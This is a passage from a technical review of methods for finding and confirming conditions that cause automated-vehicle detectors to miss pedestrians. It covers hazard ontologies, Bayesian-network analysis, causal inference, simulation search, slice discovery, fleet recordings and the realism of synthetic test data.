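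The method by Xing and colleagues traces the causal path from a triggering source to a perception error. It uses two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of things, their properties and the relations between them. One covers triggering sources: road users and obstacles that the vehicle must respond to, things it should ignore, such as leaves, and conditions such as rain and light. The other covers the stages of perception, from receiving a signal to classifying an object. For each pair of source and stage, analysts assume the worst plausible value of each property and note how badly it would affect that stage. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, for example, the source was a white lorry trailer against a bright sky, which disrupted feature extraction and caused the system to miss the trailer.

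One row for the running example might look like this, turned on its side for legibility:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera |
| Triggering source | Pedestrian, in combination with darkness |
| Property | Colour and material of the coat |
| Affected stage | Light receiving; the contrast with the road falls |
| Effect | The software extracts no clear outline, the score stays below the threshold, and the object list omits the pedestrian |
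| Condition to test | An adult in a black coat steps onto an unlit crossing 25 metres ahead of a car at 40 km/h |
| Priority | Likelihood 4 out of 4, criticality 4 out of 4 |

The criticality depends on how long the effect lasts. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 13.6 metres to stop, which leaves 11.4 metres, or about one second, to spare. Dark clothing that delays detection by two frames should be rated much less critical than dark clothing that hides the pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away. Xing and colleagues assign these ratings by judgement, and say that more laboratory and field tests are needed to quantify the relation between a condition and its effect.

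### How many predictions came true

For the road sweeper, Xing and colleagues derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources and tested 20 on a campus road. Fifteen made the vehicle behave unexpectedly, and eight of these led to risky behaviour. In six of the eight, the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, such as one squatting at the roadside or one whose legs were behind traffic barrels. The lidar still detected something, but the sweeper treated it as a fixed obstacle and tried to drive around a person who might have started walking.

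The success rate was 15 in 20, but Xing and colleagues chose those 20 as typical cases, so the rate for the other 67 could be quite different. The vehicle was also slow and did not combine its two sensors. A carton that reflects little laser light had no effect, although anyone predicting from physics would rank it as a likely trigger. At the short distances a slow vehicle needs, even a dark surface probably returns enough light to be detected.

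Zendel and colleagues checked their predictions on existing images. They chose stereo vision, in which software calculates distance from two cameras, and judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to it. Experts then marked the areas of three public datasets where these hazards appeared. All six algorithms tested made more errors in the marked areas than in the images overall, but some of the differences were small, with ratios ranging from 1.05 to 2.23. This is only indirect evidence about a neural network that misses pedestrians, because the algorithms were conventional stereo programs and the errors were wrong distances.

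### Would another team write the same list?

If different analysts would produce different lists of triggering events, any one list is weak evidence that few events are missing. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes an experiment in which several analysts apply the method to the same system independently and then compare results, but leaves the experiment to others. In CV-HAZOP, at least three people worked on each location, compared their findings and merged them into one list, but they did not publish how far the original findings had agreed.

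The follow-up study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017), gives some reason for doubt. It reports that analysts interpreted the same generic entry in considerably different ways. The researchers therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision as 117 specific entries, each describing what a test image must contain. They recommend revising such a list again after its first use.

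Zhu comes closest to a comparison between teams. She considered the usual methods poorly suited to finding new triggering conditions. The cause trees and failure worksheets in ISO 21448 record conditions already identified. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control commands, leads to new conditions but leaves the experts to brainstorm the scenarios. In her own method, experts use guide words to derive dangerous manoeuvres from a recorded driving scene, then fill in a matrix of scene elements against vehicle functions.

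Sixteen experts in four workshops analysed ten scenes from Hamburg and identified 122 conditions. Only 15 of these (12 per cent) came up in more than one scene. The conditions fell into eight broader groups, such as occlusion and road conditions, which recurred across scenes. The low overlap suggests that ten scenes were too few to reveal all the specific conditions, even if they covered most of the general kinds. The teams did not necessarily disagree, because each workshop had different scenes.

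The fourth workshop also included a session without a scene, in which the experts had only the matrix to prompt them. It produced 43 conditions in a planned 20 minutes, while the structured analysis before it had produced 20 in a planned 100 minutes. The number of conditions is a poor measure of how good a method is, because the experts were already warmed up by the later session and a quick idea may be worth less than one with a traced cause. Still, one expert said they would have preferred to brainstorm first and use the framework afterwards.

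### Lists drafted by language models

Engineers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool for this and reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had previously done by hand. This tests whether a model can complete known work, which is easier than finding what the engineers overlooked. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) instead uses an ontology to generate triggering conditions automatically. Wan judged that no mature method existed for identifying them systematically.

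*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors on STPA and found that their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. The paper also reports coverage figures for an analysis of its own tool: all 15 hazards had at least one unsafe command linked to them, and all 156 unsafe commands had a safety constraint. The program guarantees this coverage by creating a slot for each combination and deriving a constraint from it, so the figures don't show whether the model overlooked a hazard. Results can also depend on wording. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, cites work in which a model produced different scenarios from descriptions with the same meaning.

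*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, is the most direct test on missed pedestrians. Hüger asked GPT-5.5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, for 15 to 25 risky conditions, with how severe and common each was and how to recognise it in data. Six remained after a manual review: night, pedestrians near or behind vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. The model had also suggested interactions at crosswalks, but the simple signals available could not identify them reliably.

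Hüger then gave each of 1,000 street images a risk score based on the conditions it appeared to contain, and selected the 200 highest-scoring images. In 98.5 per cent of these, a small neural network missed at least one pedestrian and at least one listed condition was present. The figure was 34.0 per cent for 200 random images and 35.0 per cent for images chosen by a simple rule meant to represent human choices.

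Most of this gain follows from the definition. An image without a listed condition could not count, however many pedestrians the network missed in it. Because 634 of the 1,000 images had no listed condition, a random sample could hardly score above 37 per cent. The network missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected images (87.3 per cent) than in the random ones (95.5 per cent).

The way Hüger labelled the images helps explain this. He identified small pedestrians, crowds and pedestrians near vehicles from the output of the same kind of detector he was testing, so a distant pedestrian whom the detector missed entirely could not cause an image to be labelled risky. The selection therefore favoured images in which the detector had found somebody, which is a serious weakness in a search for misses. Hüger acknowledges the link between labelling and testing, and presents the figures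 as a measure of how productive the selection was, not of how robust the detector is. He did not measure how many relevant conditions the language model had left out.

### Failures that nobody would put on a list

All these methods rely on somebody, or a model trained on human writing, recognising a condition as difficult, but learned detectors can fail for other reasons. The reflective strips that made two braking systems fail in the night-time tests described earlier are meant to make people more visible. An analyst who combined "reflectance" with "more" might well have listed them as an improvement. Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical. They assume instead that the algorithm fails when features such as shape or colour are missing or altered, which is plausible but may not match what a particular network has learned. Finding the remaining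 causes requires searching through the detector's actual errors.

Zhu accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete and proposes asking whether it is sufficient, for example by checking how much of the operational design domain the analysed scenes cover. A structured list is useful because reviewers can see which combinations the team considered, dispute a rating, or add a row after an accident. It also exposes gaps in the test data. When Zendel and colleagues compared their 117 entries with popular stereo datasets, they found usable examples of 48 and no examples of 50. The missing entries included dried mud on the lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves across the whole scene, both of which testers could stage.

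This is a good argument for making the list, but testing everything on it still covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. The list is most useful when testers publish its coverage beside the miss rate, as Hüger recommends. Night had one of the highest weights in his scheme, but only two of the 1,000 images showed it. His selection included both, but two images are too few to support any conclusion about how the detector performs in the dark.

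## How are triggering events found that nobody predicted?

Engineers find causes that no analyst has listed by starting from the detector's errors. They can look for misses that their list doesn't explain, search simulated scenes for failures, or collect moments on the road when two detectors give conflicting results. These methods produce candidate causes, and engineers then need an experiment to show whether a candidate causes misses.

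### Misses that the experts' model does not explain

A list of conditions makes no predictions, so data cannot contradict it. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) therefore turned such a list into a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each condition to whatever it influences and a table of probabilities for each node.

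Their test car had four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other cars. The experts proposed that a miss depends on occlusion, reflection and truncation, which means that part of the object lies outside the field of view. Weather had only an indirect effect, through the light and the wetness of the road, which influence reflections. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the recordings at random. In 80 per cent of them, count how often the lidar missed a car under each combination of conditions, and enter these shares in the tables.
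2. For each car in the other 20 per cent, look up the probability of what actually happened, a detection or a miss.
3. Calculate a p-value, the share of training cases whose outcome was at least as improbable.
4. Select every scene in which more than 5 per cent of the cars have an outcome among the rarest 5 per cent.
5. Show these scenes to experts, who either name a condition that the network lacks or put the scene down to chance.
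6. Add the condition to the network, recalculate the tables and repeat the test. If it now selects fewer scenes, the new network fits better, and the experts decide whether to keep it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 8,000 of 10,000 training cars are fully visible and the lidar misses 2 per cent of them. The other 2,000 are largely hidden, and it misses 40 per cent of those. Missing a visible car is then among the rarest 1.6 per cent of outcomes and scores 1. Misses of hidden cars fill the band from 1.6 to 9.6 per cent. The limit falls within that band, so each of these misses scores 0.42. The experts examine a scene with 20 cars only if its total is above 1. They would therefore examine one with two missed visible cars, which score 2, but not one with two missed hidden cars, which score 0.85.

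Adee and colleagues recorded mostly on European motorways. They describe the data as about 20,000 instances, but their breakdown by road type adds up to 200,508. Only 863 of these are urban. On average the test selected 3.68 per cent of the test scenes. In the run on misses, the experts attributed 29 scenes to chance and saw a possible new condition in 33. The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. Five scenes showed cars loaded on a trailer. Eight contained errors in the reference labels, so some of the apparent misses may not have been lidar errors.

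| Change to the network | Change in scenes selected | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Road type affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive, too few urban data |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
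| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Adding vehicle activity made the fit worse, so a bigger network does not automatically score better with this method. But a careful analyst could have listed traffic density beforehand. Cars on a trailer are closer to what such a search is meant to find, but the recordings had no label for them, so Adee and colleagues could not test that idea. They didn't test vehicle dimensions either.

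The method cannot find a condition that never occurred in the recordings. Adee (2023) states this as an assumption in his doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*. The method can also fail to find a very common condition. If the condition affects the training and test recordings equally, the tables already contain the misses it causes, and these no longer look improbable. The method compares detections with reference data, so it also overlooks any car that the reference data omit.

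### Is it the rain, the traffic or the place?

A better fit does not prove a cause, and Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor, missing from their network, could account for the effect of traffic density. Adee's thesis also shows how much such links can distort a figure. In one part of the field of view, the lidar missed 79 per cent of largely hidden cars. After correcting for traffic density, Adee put the miss probability at 95 per cent. The uncorrected figure would have met the 80 per cent limit he uses as an example.

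Suppose a detector misses more pedestrians in rain. Raindrops may be blurring the image, or most of the rainy recordings may come from a city centre where parked cars hide people. In the second case, the location explains the misses, and testers should compare wet and dry recordings from the same streets. But if rain brings more cars onto the road and these hide pedestrians, then rain does cause the misses, though not by disturbing the sensor. Holding traffic constant would remove this part of the effect, so testers should do it when judging the sensor but not when estimating how many misses a rainy day will bring.

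Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, use the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to make such assumptions explicit. Engineers draw a graph of what may influence what. An arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out, so the missing arrows carry the real claims. The graph then determines which factors to correct for. If weather w affects both the brightness b of an object and the chance of a miss, the effect of setting the brightness is

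$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(b)) = \sum_w P(\text{miss} \mid b, w)\,P(w)$$

do(b) means setting the brightness without changing the weather. An ordinary comparison of bright and dark objects would use P(w | b) instead of P(w), so the weather would differ between them too.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give an example with illustrative data. Their probabilities lead to these miss rates:

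| Brightness of the object | Among objects that happen to be this bright | If every object were this bright |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High brightness looks best in the recordings because bright objects appear mostly in sunshine, when the detector works better. In the same weather, high brightness is the worst of the three brightness levels. An engineer who trusted the recordings would brighten the camera images, which in this example raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness instead lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

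Simulation can break such links at the source. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a lecture from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a test in the driving simulator CARLA. A car with a front camera drove straight across a junction while a cyclist turned left into its path. Neurohr drew 900 random combinations of speeds, positions, weather and up to seven parked cars. Because he drew them independently, parked cars were no more likely in rain than in sunshine. He then estimated how each condition changed the braking needed to avoid a collision:

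- Low instead of high light increased it by 0.85 m/s², or 28 per cent.
- Parked cars that blocked the view increased it by 2.01 m/s², or 82 per cent.
- Heavy rain had practically no effect, because CARLA does not implement one.

Neurohr concludes that the simulation failed for rain. A reader who saw only the number might have removed rain from the list. The result for parked cars also needs careful interpretation, because even a vehicle with a perfect detector can't see through them and would brake late. To isolate the effect of misses, a tester could repeat each run with a list of all visible objects in place of the detector's output and compare the two runs.

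Causal analysis only assesses triggering events that someone has already proposed. If the causal graph leaves out reflective clothing, the misses that the clothing causes will look random or be attributed to another condition.

### Searching simulated scenes for failures

A search algorithm can try combinations that no analyst has considered. The tester describes a scene by adjustable parameters, such as the height of the sun, the colour of a coat and the position of a parked van. The algorithm renders some random scenes, runs the detector on them and records its confidence that a pedestrian is present. Unlike random sampling, it then uses these results to choose what to test next, keeping the scenes with the lowest confidence and varying them slightly. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the sun sinks, the algorithm keeps lowering the sun until the pedestrian no longer appears in the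 detector's object list.

Full driving simulations take a lot of computing time. Foresee, a tool presented in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), saves some of it by finding near misses in simulated drives that ended safely and restarting the simulation there with small changes. The safe drives contained many near misses, and in many cases minimal changes were enough to cause a failure. However, Foresee tests the whole driving system, so the planner may have caused a collision. To use the results for perception, engineers would need to check whether the perception component's object list was wrong before the crash.

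A search also tends to return the same failure many times. Five hundred missed pedestrians that differ only by a degree in the angle of the sun amount to one finding. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which applies a search to models that describe the inside of a car, therefore assesses the diversity of failures as well as their number. The testers also rebuild failing scenes with real objects to see whether the model gives a consistent description.

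Detector searches need the same check, because a simulated miss may be due to the rendering. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 105 perception studies of how closely simulators match real sensors, including 56 on cameras, 23 on lidar and only 10 on radar. Of these three sensors, radar therefore has the least research to help engineers judge whether a simulated miss would also happen on the road.

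Testers can avoid part of the problem by darkening or blurring real recordings, or adding artificial fog, and running the detector again. Pedestrians stay in the same place, so the existing reference labels remain valid. But this tests the detector only on the people, poses and streets in the recordings.

A search cannot find a cause that its parameters leave out. If a simulator varies the colour of clothing but not how it reflects headlights, no amount of computing time will reveal that reflective strips can cause failures, as they did for two cars in the night-time braking tests.

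### Grouping misses by what they have in common

Engineers who already have thousands of recorded misses need to know what the misses have in common. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as all pedestrians wearing hats. Slice discovery is the search for slices with an unusually high error rate. Most recordings have no labels for hats or clothing, so a program has to add those labels first.

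Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each object along dimensions chosen in advance. A second program then checked every attribute and every pair of attributes. In most experiments, it reported groups of objects, called slices, whose error rate was at least 1.5 times the average.

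CLIP makes mistakes, and these hide weaknesses. Suppose only 60 per cent of the people it labels as wearing a hat really wear one, while 98 per cent of its "no hat" labels are right. The detector misses 33 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second. Correct detections of bareheaded people have diluted the first figure. If the detector's errors don't depend on CLIP's, the true miss rate for people in hats is

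$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.98 - 0.04 \times (1 - 0.60)}{0.60 + 0.98 - 1} = 0.53$$

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how reliable the labels were. They tested the method on an image classifier that should have recognised a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits, for which correct labels exist. The classifier failed on 5.6 per cent of them. The seven worst slices all involved hats, which apparently led the classifier to report an object instead of a person. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent, while the estimate was 38 per cent before correction and 61 per cent after it. The correction can also make the estimate too high. For people in hats without a beard, it gave 69 per cent when the true rate was 51 per cent. Without the correction, the slice ranked worst would have been people with hats and pale skin, and CLIP labels pale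 skin badly.

These photographs are real, but they are portraits, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that CLIP's labels get worse on street scenes, where people are small, poorly lit or partly hidden. Hüger's language-model study defined some of its slices by simpler signals. Hüger identified night by the average brightness and the share of dark pixels, and motion blur by a measure of sharpness. These signals take little computation and are easy to check, but they can't be used to distinguish details such as a hat and a hood.

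Slice discovery along fixed dimensions has an obvious limit for anyone looking for the unpredicted, since it can only find weaknesses in dimensions that somebody has defined. It can still turn up an unexpected value or combination. Other methods group images by their similarity inside a neural network and need no dimensions at all. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested three of them on the same portraits:

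| Method | Error rate in its worst group | Share of all misses in that group | Description of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 62% | 64% | Too generic to help |
| Spotlight | 92% | 33% | None |
| SVM FD | 43% | 24% | Mentions hats, but not the combinations |

The groups overlapped little with the true worst slices, so they may have contained weaknesses that the fixed dimensions leave out. But nobody could say what these weaknesses were, even after looking through sample images. An engineer who doesn't know what the images in a group have in common cannot collect more like them or stage the same situation on a test track.

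Language models can suggest an explanation, but it remains a guess. *VISLIX* (2025) shows generated explanations for a group of false alarms in which a detector reported cars. Several attribute the errors to the similar shape of buses, and another to a red car on the back of a truck. All sound plausible, and only a test could show which are correct.

### Disagreement in fleet recordings

If a condition occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, a single test car driven 2,000 hours a year would encounter it once in 50 years. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars, each driven for an hour a day, would encounter it about once a day. Nobody can label that much data, so the cars have to select automatically which moments to save. For example, a car can save a short recording whenever two sources of information about an object conflict.

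| Comparison | A miss shows up when | A miss stays hidden when |
|---|---|---|
| Between sensors | The lidar tracks something the size of a person and the camera reports nothing | Both sensors miss the person |
| Between successive frames | A pedestrian disappears from the object list without leaving the view or going behind anything | The detector never reports the pedestrian at all |
| Between the car's detector and a stronger offline model | The offline model finds a person whom the car missed | The person looks unfamiliar to both models, or the sensors recorded too little |

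The offline model can be larger than one that runs in a car, and it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a pedestrian becomes clearly visible at 10 metres, the model can track the same person back through the recording to 40 metres, where the car's detector reported nothing. But it works from the same measurements as the detector, so even a better model won't find a pedestrian whom glare has wiped out in every frame.

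*Failing to Learn*, an early attempt to find misses automatically, compared successive frames and the left and right images of a stereo camera. Comparing two cameras a short distance apart catches some momentary errors, but low sun blinds both. Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio signals, so their detections are more likely to differ from the camera's in that situation.

Most disagreements may still be uninteresting. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians an hour and the camera misses one in 1,000 of them, while the lidar reports one ghost an hour. Ten of every 11 disagreements are then ghosts. Requiring the object to move like a person for about a second would remove many of the ghosts, but would also discard pedestrians who stand still.

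Saved disagreements help identify causes, but they don't directly give a miss rate because they leave out encounters in which both sources agreed, rightly or wrongly. The method is weakest when one condition affects every source at once. For example, a heavy snow shower can hide a pedestrian from both camera and lidar, so the most dangerous misses can produce no disagreement.

### From a cluster of misses to a confirmed triggering event

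Suppose one of these methods finds a cluster of missed pedestrians, most of them in dark coats beside parked vans at dusk. The cause could be the coat, the van, the light or a combination. It could also be chance, because a search that tries many slices of the data will always find some bad ones. Nine yes-or-no attributes, taken singly and in pairs, give 162 slices. If none of the attributes mattered and a tester applied a 5 per cent significance test to each slice, about eight would still appear significant.

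The tester should therefore look for the pattern in recordings that the search did not use. If the miss rate is high there as well, the next step is to stage the scene on a test track and see whether the detector misses the mannequin. A simulator can replace the test track if it reproduces the suspected mechanism. Neurohr's result for rain shows that a simulation may find no effect only because nobody programmed one.

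Then the tester changes one factor and keeps the rest the same. Kidd and Spivey did this with the reflective strips, but a perception tester would also need to record the object list.

More runs make it easier to distinguish a real effect from chance. If the detector misses the mannequin in four of five runs with strips and in one of five without, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one experiment in five. With 14 misses in 20 runs against 3 in 20, the figure is about one in 1,000. Each run counts once, however many frames it contains, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing.

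Important factors need testing in pairs as well as singly, because the effect of one can depend on another. In an illustrative model of two combined sensors by Gansch and colleagues, compared with light traffic and no occlusion, misses are 4 times as common with heavy occlusion alone, 8 times as common with dense traffic alone, and 32 times as common with both. Occlusion therefore adds eight times as many misses in dense traffic as in light traffic. A tester who tried it only in light traffic would confirm that it causes misses but badly underestimate how many it adds in dense traffic.

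A confirmed event joins the known hazardous scenarios in Area 2, and engineers can work on a remedy. Koopmann and colleagues recommend checking the remedy the same way, by testing whether it reduces the effect of that specific condition. For example, keeping a larger distance from everything would improve the average but would not show that the car handles the condition better.

Testers will be unable to explain some clusters of misses. For example, the detector may miss the pedestrian every time they replay the recording, but changing the coat, the van or the light makes no clear difference. Such a case does not yet count as a triggering event, because the condition that causes the misses is unknown. The recordings are still worth keeping as a test for every new software version, since the misses are real.

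## Where does test data for rare conditions come from?

Testers need many encounters with pedestrians in fog to confirm that fog makes a detector miss pedestrians and to measure how often it does. Ordinary driving supplies very few, so testers also stage encounters, add simulated fog to existing recordings, or generate sensor data by computer. These methods are faster than waiting for fog, but the detector may miss different pedestrians in these tests than it would on the road.

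### Why ordinary driving yields so few cases

A useful encounter needs the condition, the object and a distance at which a miss matters, all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that visibility is below 200 metres during 0.5 per cent of driving hours. In such fog, a pedestrian crosses ahead of the car once every two hours. In one crossing in ten, the pedestrian is near enough that the car must react and far enough away that it can still stop. The number of useful encounters per hour is then

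$$0.005 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.00025$$

or one in 4,000 hours. If one pedestrian in 20 wears reflective strips on black clothing, that combination turns up once in 80,000 hours, and 100 examples take 8 million hours.

Each condition's frequency has to be measured when the conditions before it already hold. If pedestrians cross once an hour in clear weather but once every two hours in fog, a tester who used the clear-weather figure for fog would expect twice as many encounters as the car will meet. A tester can also expect too few, for example by using a year-round figure for dark coats when people wear them mostly in the foggy months.

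### What each source offers

| Source | Cost | Control | Realism | Misses it can provoke | Misses it cannot provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random road recording | Low per hour, very high per rare case | Almost none | Full | Any that occur in traffic, including unpredicted ones | Those too rare for the hours driven |
| Targeted drives in bad weather | Moderate, with time spent waiting | Weather and route | Full | Those the chosen weather causes | Those that need other conditions |
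| Proving ground or weather chamber | High per scene | High | Real sensors, but mannequins and artificial rain | Staged combinations, including dangerous ones | Those that depend on natural crowds or rain |
| Effects added to recordings | Low | High for the effect, none for the scene | Real scene, approximate effect | Those from lost contrast, blur or missing lidar points | Those from people and streets not in the recordings |
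| Sensor simulation | High to build, low per test | Very high | Depends on the sensor model | Those from effects in the model | Those from effects nobody programmed |
| Generative models | High to train, low per scene | Through text and scene layout | Convincing to look at, physically uncertain | Those from unusual objects and weather | Those from sensor effects the model has not learned |

Targeted driving can save a lot of time. In the example above, a car driven only in fog has a useful encounter every 20 hours instead of every 4,000. However, the resulting miss rate applies only to fog, so testers must weight it by fog's 0.5 per cent share of driving time before they include it in a rate for all driving.

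Hoss and colleagues point out that public roads offer many different scenarios with little effort for each. On a proving ground, they note, testers can stage a specific scenario, but this takes much more work and the rain may be unrealistic. In a weather chamber, testers expose real sensors to artificial rain, fog or spray, though only at distances that fit inside the building. Few researchers have used a chamber to study how simulation differs from reality; *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* found chambers in only three of 235 studies.

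### Adding weather to real recordings

Repeated drives along one street in different weather do not isolate the effect of the weather, because the traffic changes too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, avoided this by editing 7,481 labelled images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They added fog, darkness, rain and snow at adjustable strengths. For fog, they estimated the distance d of each pixel in metres and let through a share of its light equal to

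$$e^{-0.06\,s\,d}$$

where s is the strength of the fog, from 0 to 1. At full strength, 22 per cent of the light from a car 25 metres away reaches the camera, and 5 per cent from a car at 50 metres.

They then ran three vehicle detectors on the edited images and required an F1 score of at least 0.65. F1 combines misses (false negatives, FN) and false alarms (false positives, FP) into one score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives.

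| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, medium fog and full darkness | Conditions passed, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The best detector in clear weather is the only one that fails in this mixture of fog and darkness, although it passes in far more conditions overall. Test results for one detector therefore do not apply to another. When Li and colleagues used one detector's limits to predict where another would fail, the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.95 to 34.5 per cent. F1 has a drawback for studying misses, because a detector can miss more cars and keep the same score if it also makes fewer false detections.

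Some evidence suggests that artificial weather is a fair substitute for real weather when comparing models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared model performance on artificially degraded images and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The two averages were strongly correlated. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also found positive correlations for individual effects, and concludes that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. That goes too far for safety testing, because a reliable ranking of models doesn't show that a model misses the same pedestrians in real and artificial fog. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested only models that assign a class to every pixel, not detectors that report objects.

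A generator made for training data can be unsuitable for testing. *AutoAWG* (2026) presents a program that changes the weather in real driving videos, and reports as a strength that detection scores on the altered frames stay close to those on the originals. This suggests that the program preserves the cars and pedestrians, but since real fog makes detection harder, it could also mean that the artificial fog is too easy for the detector.

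### Do simulated misses match real ones?

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) simulates heavy snow at night by combining the 500-metre visibility limit mentioned earlier with less than 1 lux of light and a reduction factor of 0.8 on road friction. Testers run the function with and without these settings and treat the condition as a confirmed trigger if the results differ enough. But if the simulator only shortens the visible range and darkens the scene, the test leaves out snow that sticks to the sensor.

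*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to engineers at several companies, a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, while one that produces failures that wouldn't occur in reality gives false alarms and wastes engineers' time.

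Testers can measure both errors by running the detector on matched real and simulated scenes and comparing the results for each object. The following invented results are for 200 pedestrians:

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 2 | 8 |
| Found in reality | 8 | 182 |

The miss rate is 5 per cent in both simulation and reality, and the results agree for 92 per cent of the pedestrians, but the simulation reproduces only two of the ten real misses. Because most objects are easy to detect, overall agreement can be high even when the simulation is nearly useless for finding misses. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* reports 89 per cent agreement for 53 scenes rebuilt inside a real car, and the same caution applies because that figure includes shared successes as well as shared failures.

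Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, compared individual objects in 90 KITTI images and their synthetic counterparts. They ignored small objects as too distant to matter. In one real image, the detector missed two of six nearby cars. It found both in the synthetic version but missed a different car. They adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to reduce such disagreements. With the best settings, the total disagreement over the 90 pairs still ranged from 105 to 592, depending on the detector and the image generator. These totals combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how many real misses the synthetic images would have hidden.

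Many studies use simpler measures, such as how similar the images look. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a structural similarity to real camera images of 0.21 for pure simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality, which combines real and virtual content. Mixed reality also reduced the lidar error by over 60 per cent. However, the perception tests covered distances of only 40 to 160 centimetres. Visual similarity also does not guarantee that a detector will respond the same way. Cheng and colleagues explain that differences a person cannot see can change a neural network's output.

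Even when a network's outputs for a real image and its synthetic version match, it may have relied on different parts of each image. A detector might find a synthetic pedestrian in fog because of a sharp outline that real fog would blur. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) searched for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount, then compared where these changes fell in the real and synthetic versions. Across ten image generators, similar outputs were at best a weak and inconsistent sign that the network had used similar evidence. The three networks they tested predicted steering, drivable road area and lane lines, so the result may differ for pedestrian detectors.

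### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Neural reconstruction turns recordings of a real drive into a three-dimensional model of the scene. Testers can then move the car or remove a road user and render new sensor data. Two common techniques are neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a neural network represents the scene, and Gaussian splatting, which builds it from many small, soft-edged blobs.

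*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) compares three camera detectors on real nuScenes images and on rendered versions of the same views:

| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, rendered images | Relative drop | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77% |

Detection agreement measures how closely detections on the real and rendered images match. PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but a tester who had only the rendered ones would consider BEVFormer much better. Further training on images with typical rendering errors reduced the drops to between 14 and 32 per cent. The test then applies to the retrained detector, so it is relevant only to cars that use that version.

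The comparison left out night scenes and heavy rain because at the time no neural rendering method for driving data could reproduce lens flare or water spray. The method treated every moving object as rigid, an assumption that fits a car better than a walking pedestrian.

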